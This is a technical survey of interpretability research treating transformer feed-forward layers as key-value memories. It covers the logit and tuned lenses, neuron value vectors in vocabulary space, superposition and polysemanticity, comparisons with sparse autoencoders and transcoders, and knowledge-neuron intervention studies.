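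The logit lens depends on the same assumption. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers is often the current input token.

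The logit lens can also be biased toward certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. At most layers the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same. By comparison, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

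Their solution was to learn a translation for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the residual vector h by a learned matrix A and adds a learned offset b before it applies the final normalization and the unembedding U:

TunedLens(h) = LN(Ah + b) U.

Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A and b to reproduce its final predictions. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models they tested. A translation learned for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so the representation seems to change gradually with depth.

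This gradual change could explain why Geva and colleagues could read only the upper values as predictions. It also means that an unreadable value in an early layer isn't necessarily meaningless. But the tuned lens doesn't show what such a value means, because Belrose and colleagues fitted its translations to whole residual vectors, not to the contributions of single neurons.

### Values as concepts

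A value can be informative without naming the next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked whether the tokens that a value favors have something in common. They began by working out what adding a value does to a prediction. If a neuron with coefficient m adds mv to the residual stream, the logit of a token w changes by m(e_w·v), where e_w is the token's column of the unembedding. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, this multiplies the token's probability by

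exp(m(e_w·v)),

before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If m is 2 and e_w·v is 0.5, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If e_w·v is −0.5, the factor is about 0.37.

This calculation leaves out normalization, which GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before the unembedding. To measure the effect, the 2022 study compared the top 30 tokens for each GPT-2 value with and without normalization. The lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, while the lists for values had almost no overlap with those for random vectors.

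Annotators then looked for patterns shared by at least four of each value's top 30 tokens, for 160 values from the earlier study's Wikipedia model and 120 from a 12-layer GPT-2. One list began "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers", and another contained relative pronouns such as "which", "whose" and "whom". This time there was a control, a set of random vectors whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as those of real values. In the Wikipedia model, annotators matched 55.1% of the values' top tokens to a concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%.

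The control shows how easily people find patterns in noise, but the values differ from the random vectors more clearly than these totals suggest. In the Wikipedia model's random vectors, annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts, only names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of the values' tokens to semantic concepts, compared with 4% of the random vectors' tokens.

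Annotators also examined the complete outputs of feed-forward layers as a second control, since these outputs are mixtures of the same values. They matched only 19.7% of the outputs' top tokens to concepts in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, excluding concepts made up of stop words and punctuation. A layer's summed values are harder to interpret than the individual values, which is a reason to study the neurons separately.

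Concepts appeared in every layer of both models, including layers where the values had failed to predict the next word. Annotators matched 40% to 70% of the tokens in each layer of the Wikipedia model to concepts, and 20% to 65% in GPT-2. In these two models, lower-layer values can be interpreted at least partly through the unembedding, and some of them seem to represent a topic or a type of word rather than a specific next word. Geva and colleagues believe the figures are underestimates. Annotators needed an average of 8.5 minutes per list and had to judge rare words and word fragments without any context.

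If these readings are right, switching on a value should push the model's text toward the concept that value represents. The 2022 study tested this on toxic language. The team searched GPT-2 for values whose top tokens included words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", chose ten of them, and fixed their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity also rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model became worse at predicting ordinary text.

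Switching on ten other values, drawn at random from those whose top tokens an automatic rater scored as non-toxic, reduced toxic completions only to 52.7%. This was a much smaller drop, so the content of the chosen values mattered. However, a coefficient of 3 is high for this model, and the experiment doesn't show how GPT-2 uses these neurons without intervention. That requires tests on ordinary inputs.

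### How values combine into a prediction

In the Wikipedia model, a feed-forward layer usually did not act as the simplest kind of memory, in which one key matches and its value supplies the answer. In their first study, Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 prefixes that it had not seen in training. A typical prefix activated between 400 and 2,000 neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's whole output was not the top token of any single value in that layer. This figure is high, given that each layer has 4,096 values that could match by coincidence.

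Cases where at least one value agreed with the layer's output were often easy predictions. The token to be predicted was a common stop word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual neurons and combine many neurons to handle the rest.

Predictions also develop from layer to layer. The study applied the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each feed-forward layer. In the bottom few layers, the top token already matched the model's final prediction in about a third of cases, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. At each layer the stream's top token usually survived the addition of the feed-forward output, even though that output usually had a different top token. When the top token did change, it rarely changed to the feed-forward layer's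 own favorite. Most often a third token took over, as in this invented example:

| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the residual stream | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Score in the feed-forward output | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If "Paris" scores highest in the residual stream and "Rome" scores highest in the feed-forward output, "London" can still win by scoring fairly well in both. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the feed-forward layer might work by vetoing the residual stream's top prediction. They examined by hand 100 cases where the last layer changed the prediction. In 66 of them the new word was unrelated in meaning ("people" became "same"), and in the other 34 it was related ("later" became "earlier").

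Gupta and colleagues' results for larger models make the early agreement less impressive. They used the tuned lens on four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, and found that later layers replace 60% to 80% of the top tokens from early layers. That leaves 20% to 40% unchanged, similar to the third that Geva and colleagues found. But at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, and those ten also account for about a third of the model's final predictions. So an early guess of "the" will often be right even if the model has computed nothing specific to the text.

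The tuned lens may contribute to this pattern, because a probe trained to match the final prediction does best by favoring common tokens when the vector contains little information about that prediction. Gupta and colleagues confirmed part of their account without the probe. They copied residual vectors from prompts about the sentiment of a sentence into prompts with multiple-choice questions. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the vectors came from early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from later layers. These vectors contain the output of attention as well as feed-forward layers, so the result applies to the model as a whole.

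### Promotion and suppression

The 2022 study by Geva and colleagues returned to the idea of a veto and reached a different conclusion. In each layer it selected the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured by the size of the coefficient times the length of the value. It then compared two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual answer to the top of the ranking, where it stays. In an elimination event, a feed-forward layer pushes the current top token down the ranking. For a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten neurons gave the token in question these scores, averaged over events:

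| Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A few neurons strongly promote the tokens that rise to the top. For tokens that fall, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which suggests that they fall because other tokens overtake them. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. However, the ten neurons analyzed usually account for only about 5% of a layer's total contribution, and just over 10% in some layers, so thousands of small negative contributions could matter without appearing in the table.

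Certain groups of neurons tend to be active when a prediction is already settled, so a simple rule based on them could determine when to stop the Wikipedia model early. The rule skipped 20% of the layers on average and gave the model's usual answer 94.1% of the time. Classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well, skipping 18.8% of the layers with 94.4% accuracy, so the dominant neurons carry a similar amount of information about whether the prediction is settled.

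In the 2022 data, some neurons in the last few layers gave the leading token strongly negative scores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found many such neurons by examining output weights in five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged, while suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Prediction neurons become more common after the midpoint of the model, but suppression neurons dominate at the end. The paper therefore amends the 2022 study's claim to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts.

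Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a neuron that lowers the logits of years is most active when the next token is a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that together with the neurons that promote years they give a better-calibrated estimate.

Early layers have a different kind of suppression. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that detect specific tokens. Each neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. This criterion covers all of a neuron's activations on a sample of five million tokens, so it avoids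 the weakness of looking only at the strongest ones.

The largest model had 5,351 such detectors, most of them for variants of a single word. They fit the claim about keys very well, though they are a small fraction of the model's more than two million feed-forward neurons. Their values are more surprising, because more than 80% of the detectors have a value that points away from the token they detect. A detector for "weather" in layer 5, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, but suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues explain that the residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up representing the next one, so the model uses these neurons to remove information about the current token that is no longer needed.

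We can look for this kind of behavior without running any text by comparing a neuron's input and output weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for 12 recent models with gated layers, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They measured the cosine between the direction a neuron reads and the direction it writes. A clearly positive cosine means the neuron strengthens roughly what it has detected, which they call enrichment, and a clearly negative one means the neuron weakens it, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in early-middle layers and negative in the last ones.

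In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and about half of those in layers 7 to 11, write approximately along a direction that they read. The cosines between the two directions are nearly always well below 1, so these neurons add something related to their input, not an exact copy of it. Writing along a direction they read sounds more like amplification than looking up an association, but Gerstner and Schütze suggest that a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin", which would fit the memory view. They have not yet tested this by removing neurons.

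It is also harder to identify a single key in a gated neuron, because it has two sets of input weights. In most neurons the two sets are nearly orthogonal, but Gerstner and Schütze found several cases in which both detect the same concept in different ways. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" after "Oh" only when both matches are positive, which makes the detection more precise than it could be with a single key. The older GPT-2, which has no gates, has most of its depletion neurons in earlier layers, the reverse of the pattern in gated models. Both studies by Geva and colleagues used models without gates, so this difference is a reason to be cautious about applying their findings to current models.

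### Neurons that the vocabulary does not explain

Voita and colleagues found neurons in the OPT models that respond to a token's position in the sequence rather than to patterns in the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons each respond to certain ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole sequence without redundancy. Their values do not seem to correspond to meaningful distributions over the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues conclude that the memory view is right about some neurons but not about feed-forward layers in general. They also found that in some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. These neurons may be unused or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

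A value can also affect the prediction without favoring any token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. Its value is nearly orthogonal to the unembedding, so a list of its top tokens would reveal little about it. But adding a long vector to the residual stream increases the standard deviation by which the final normalization divides, which shrinks every other contribution. In the earlier example with logits of 12 for "Paris" and 10 for "London", halving both would make "Paris" about 2.7 times as probable as "London" instead of 7.4 times. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token hardly changed.

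### Splitting a neuron's weights into several concepts

A list of top tokens may be incomplete even for neurons that do work through the vocabulary, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions and interprets each one separately. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few scores are far from the rest. In the version they use, it is zero when the scores follow a bell curve. A vector that strongly promotes the names of drinks and has little effect on other tokens would have high kurtosis.

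Avrahamy and colleagues also measured how the kurtosis of values changes during training. In OLMo-2 7B, it started near zero, rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in the middle and final layers. The algebra of the memory view holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so this rise is useful evidence that training gives values a structure in the vocabulary that they did not have before.

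Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a rotated copy v that minimizes

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where U is the unembedding and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards a concentrated set of tokens, and the rest of the expression penalizes directions that are far from the original weights. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The results, called vocabulary channels, together reconstruct nearly all of the original vector.

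For 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the ordinary projection. Their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000. If the channels are real, lists of 30 tokens like those in the 2022 study show only a small part of what a neuron's weights contain. But a rank near the middle of the vocabulary means the original vector hardly favors these tokens, so the search may have created the channels rather than discovered them.

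Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel and write texts that either matched the description or did not. They counted a channel as faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with a chance level of 17% to 25%. Features from sparse autoencoders, a rival way of decomposing a model's vectors, passed at a rate of 33% to 49%. Many channels therefore describe the neuron's behavior, but in three of the four layers about half or nearly half failed the test.

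In another test, they took each text that strongly activated a neuron and removed from the neuron's input weights the channel that best matched the text's vector. The activation fell almost to zero, whereas removing other channels barely changed it. This result is less convincing than it looks because it follows partly from how they chose the channel. Subtracting the direction that overlaps most with an input will usually reduce the dot product most.

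Descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly capture its peak activity well but miss some of what it does at moderate levels, where the labels in the original study of keys are also least reliable. Avrahamy and colleagues found evidence of this when they combined ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared it with descriptions that other methods based on those texts. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model judge preferred ROTATE's description to that of the strongest such method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, a simpler method that combined top texts with the ordinary vocabulary projection nearly tied with ROTATE.

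## Whether a single neuron holds a single memory

The memory view treats each neuron as one entry, with a key that matches one kind of input and a value that is added to the layer's output. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated kinds of input, don't fit this view. The best-known example, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A polysemantic feed-forward neuron still has only one value, so it writes along the same direction for every topic it responds to. Because such neurons seemed to be the norm in language models, much of the field gave up on interpreting individual neurons and trained separate networks to find better units. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have returned to individual neurons and found them easier to understand than that decision implied.

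### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each one with a combination of neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the model uses, such as the text being about Colorado. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that some neurons matched single features, but that this seemed rare in large language models.

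Four neurons are enough to show how it works. They form six different pairs, so we can assign one feature to each pair. When a feature is present, both of its neurons switch on with an activation of 1. A later layer can check for the feature on neurons 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. The result is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if any other single feature is. Each neuron takes part in three features, and these need have nothing in common. Someone who collects the inputs that activate neuron 1 will therefore find three unrelated kinds.

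The scheme fails when features occur together. If the features on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 3 and 4 are both present, all four neurons are on, and the check is positive for all six features. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, but mix-ups would become common long before a model had used them all.

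In this example, the layer adds v₁ + v₂ for the first feature and also uses v₁ in its response to two other features. The layer is still a memory, but no single value holds any of the items it stores. The hand-built memory of Nichani and colleagues is an extreme case, since every value contains a little of every answer.

Finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as one possible reason for it. Suppose a model has two features and two neurons, and the first neuron responds to either feature while the second responds to only one. The first neuron is polysemantic even though the model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

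Superposition could also occur in only some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in feed-forward neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs compression far more. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, for example, 65,536 neurons all write to a stream of 1,024 dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still hold the older view that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on the context.

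### Learned features in place of neurons

If features are combinations of neurons, someone has to find the right combinations. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to do this. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as a feed-forward layer's activations or its output, and computes

z = ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc), then x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The list z is usually several times longer than x. In the classic version, training minimizes

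‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

so the network has to reproduce x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Six hidden units would solve the four-neuron example exactly. The unit for the first feature would have input weights (1, 1, 0, 0), an offset of −1 and output weights (1, 1, 0, 0).

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small one-layer transformer, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A person then rated samples of the neurons and features for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

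A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, so its input weights are keys and its output weights are values. Switching from neurons to learned features therefore changed the entries in the memory but kept the key-value structure. A transcoder is an even closer parallel because it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. It amounts to a wider, sparser memory that can replace the original.

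But the new entries belong to the second network, which only approximates the first. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. So the model may not use a feature even if it is interpretable.

### Neurons and learned features on the same tests

For several years, few researchers checked how much better learned features were than the neurons they replaced. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on SAEBench, a benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders. They treated each neuron's memory coefficient as a feature's activation and its value as the feature's direction. In one variant they kept only the ten largest coefficients for each token and set the rest to zero.

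Four of the measures need explaining. For the description score, a language model summarizes the texts that activate a unit and then uses the summary to predict where the unit will be active in new text. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can read properties such as sentiment from the units. Absorption is high when a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", takes up many units, so lower is better. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the units reproduce. These are the results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

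| Measure | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Absorption | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Explained variance | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage over neurons. On the description score, neurons are 0.03 above the random baseline in the last column, and sparse autoencoder features are 0.10 above it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the margins are about 0.10 and 0.16. The differences between methods and the differences from random weights are all smaller than the reported error margins. The test is therefore too noisy to establish that neurons are as good as learned features, because by the same standard a network with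 random weights would be as good as either.

The ten strongest neurons are almost as easy to describe as sparse autoencoder features, but they reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. Describing them therefore explains only a small part of what the layer adds to the residual stream.

Another test in the set, RAVEL, bears most directly on stored facts. It measures whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent that Japan is in, without changing others, such as its capital. In Gemma 2 2B, editing either neurons or learned features left the other attributes unchanged at least 94% of the time. But the edits changed the intended attribute in only about 1% of cases or fewer, and an edit with no effect would score almost the same, so neither kind of unit gave the researchers a reliable way to change a single fact.

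One of the researchers also read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons and 50 units from each of the other methods, without knowing which method a unit came from. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. The annotators in 2021 had found a pattern for every key, but their rule was looser and required only three similar prefixes out of 25.

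Ye and colleagues tested whether learned features and neurons are the same units, which would explain similar scores. They compared the output directions of the layer's 9,216 neurons with those of a transcoder's 16,384 features. Only 527 pairs had a cosine above 0.9, while 41% of the neurons and 66% of the features had no counterpart with a cosine above 0.3. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or produced features that the model doesn't have, and Ye and colleagues could not tell which.

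*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is more favorable to neurons, concluding that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". The two findings are compatible, since about 31% of the features in the earlier comparison fell between the two cutoffs. The 2026 paper also notes that when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start, the features that fail to reappear are mostly those that don't line up with neurons. This is a good reason to take neurons seriously as units, because a feature that depends on the transcoder's random start is a poor candidate for something stored in the original network.

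### One main job for each sign

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes that superposition was ever the right explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

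A gated neuron can add its value or subtract it, depending on the sign of its activation. Cammarata counts these two signs, or poles, as separate cases. If 90% of poles have one job, the share of neurons with one job at each pole must be lower than 90%, unless the exceptions always occur at both poles of the same neuron. It would be 81% if the two poles were independent. Even those neurons would hold two entries in the memory view, one that adds the value and one that subtracts it.

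Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. If superposition is the explanation, a network with too little room should pack unrelated things together, whereas on Cammarata's account its neurons should cover broader categories. Cammarata retrained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader categories in the small ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This evidence comes only from image models, and the case for language models rests more on the audits.

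Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on judgment. It changes with how many of the weak activations are included and with what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as part of one job, but a stricter rater could count three. An automated tool had also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases the next word turned out to be "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed what the neuron was predicting.

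The essay drew objections within days. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, which is close to Potts's first point. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

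If a high share of neurons were describable, the memory view would imply that most entries have a recognizable subject, but not that each entry is a single fact. A neuron whose subject is Colorado, for example, could help the model produce facts about Denver, the Rockies and the Colorado River.

### How many neurons a token needs

Potts and Hilton were responding only to the essay. In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few small feed-forward networks, or experts, chosen from a larger set. The chosen experts in each layer have a total of 4,096 neurons. The team kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next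 token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that would raise perplexity by about 6%.

This supports one part of the memory view by showing that the response to a token comes mostly from a small share of the entries. It is only weak evidence that each entry is a single memory, because superposition also requires sparse activity. If too many features were active at once, they would interfere with one another. In the four-neuron example, any one feature leaves half the neurons at zero, yet every neuron is polysemantic.

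Average loss is also a crude way to study facts, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy or depend on grammar and the immediate context. If the weak activations included what the model needs for some rare fact, losing it would hardly change the average.

The result also came from a single model. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the question around. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, those without experts, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

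| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, far from a lookup in which a few keys match. Larger models are more selective in proportion, but a complete account of what they do on one token gets longer. (Researchers who trace a circuit for one particular prediction can work with a smaller set, because they don't need to preserve everything else the model does.)

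The figure for Goodfire's model is low partly because the test left out each layer's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the chosen experts. By inneratom-ai's calculation, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule once the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss, which is still sparser than any Gemma 3 model.

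Experts can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. A router chooses which experts process each token, so an expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert. If those tokens are mostly similar, each neuron will seem to respond to a narrow range of things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

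### Predicting when a neuron fires

A description of a neuron is more useful if it helps someone predict what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A language model given only a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

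The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate the neuron with random text, which is an easy test. The description "place names in the western United States" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" would. The written texts are a harder test, because a description that missed what the neuron responds to most would be unlikely to produce a record activation. Both tests show that someone can predict when the neuron will activate, which concerns its key, but they leave open what its value contains.

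In a third test, the team removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. In the range of strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Because the guessed activations multiply the neuron's real value, this result shows that the description captures much of the neuron's behavior that affects the output. But the test doesn't require knowing what that value means.

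Tigges and colleagues also redefined polysemanticity. They sorted each neuron's activations into modes according to which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons they affected. Activations on texts about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

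All of this applies best to strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and descriptions of neurons are most precise in the same range. Weak activations are far more numerous and remain largely unexplained.

The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results are based on, and whether they would hold for unusual inputs such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Patterns learned from the prompt are a particularly good test of the memory view, because a rule that appears only in the prompt can't be among the patterns that the model stored in training. Descriptions based on stored patterns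 might therefore predict the neurons' behavior poorly there.

### One value in several facts

Most work on polysemanticity is about what makes a neuron fire, which depends on its key. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs. It promotes the token by subtracting its value vector. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

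Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This seems hard to reconcile with ROTATE, which split single neurons into many vocabulary channels. The results may differ because ROTATE searches the weights, where a direction can be present without much effect on any prediction, whereas Shone and Dunlap examined contributions on particular inputs. Their count also includes only concepts contributed at the same time, so it would miss a neuron that could promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

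They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Reading a middle layer's values through the vocabulary is therefore more reasonable than the logit lens's failures had suggested, though the tuned lens had already provided similar evidence.

If values are cleaner than keys, neurons should be better at changing a model's behavior, which uses the value, than at detecting things, which uses the key. A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is consistent with this. Neurons selected by what activates them and what they contribute steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The labels gave those classifiers an advantage, so the comparison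 isn't a clean test of keys against values.

Facts turned out not to be stored in single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the capacity argument, since a layer that stores more associations than it has neurons must reuse neurons across associations. The result also means that a neuron can have a clear meaning without storing any one fact by itself. Switching off the "John" neuron would weaken the model's support for the right answers about both the Gospel and the password cracker, but might not make it get either one wrong.

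## Intervention tests of whether feed-forward layers store facts

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and better-known study than Shone and Dunlap's, drew a more optimistic conclusion about individual neurons. It reported that BERT expresses each fact through a handful of feed-forward neurons, and that switching them off weakens its expression of the fact. Reading a neuron's key and value cannot show that it affects an answer. Dai and colleagues could show this because they changed the model and measured the result, but it is harder to show that the neuron stores the answer.

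### Neurons tied to a fact

Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank. The score applies integrated gradients to a neuron instead of an input token. The method raises the neuron's memory coefficient from zero to its actual value a in 20 steps, and adds up the gradients of P, the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin":

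score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0).

The second equality is the completeness property for a single variable. Apart from the small error from using 20 steps, a neuron's score is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if someone switched off that neuron alone.

A neuron can also score highly because it handles the grammar or wording of the prompt. To filter out such neurons, the team used an average of 8.6 wordings for each relation. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring neuron, then kept only those that recurred across most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, most of them in BERT's top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 of these neurons, while two facts about different relations shared almost none.

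The team adjusted the cutoff for recurrence until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the average of four is not a finding about BERT. Hundreds of lower-scoring neurons could still have a large combined effect.

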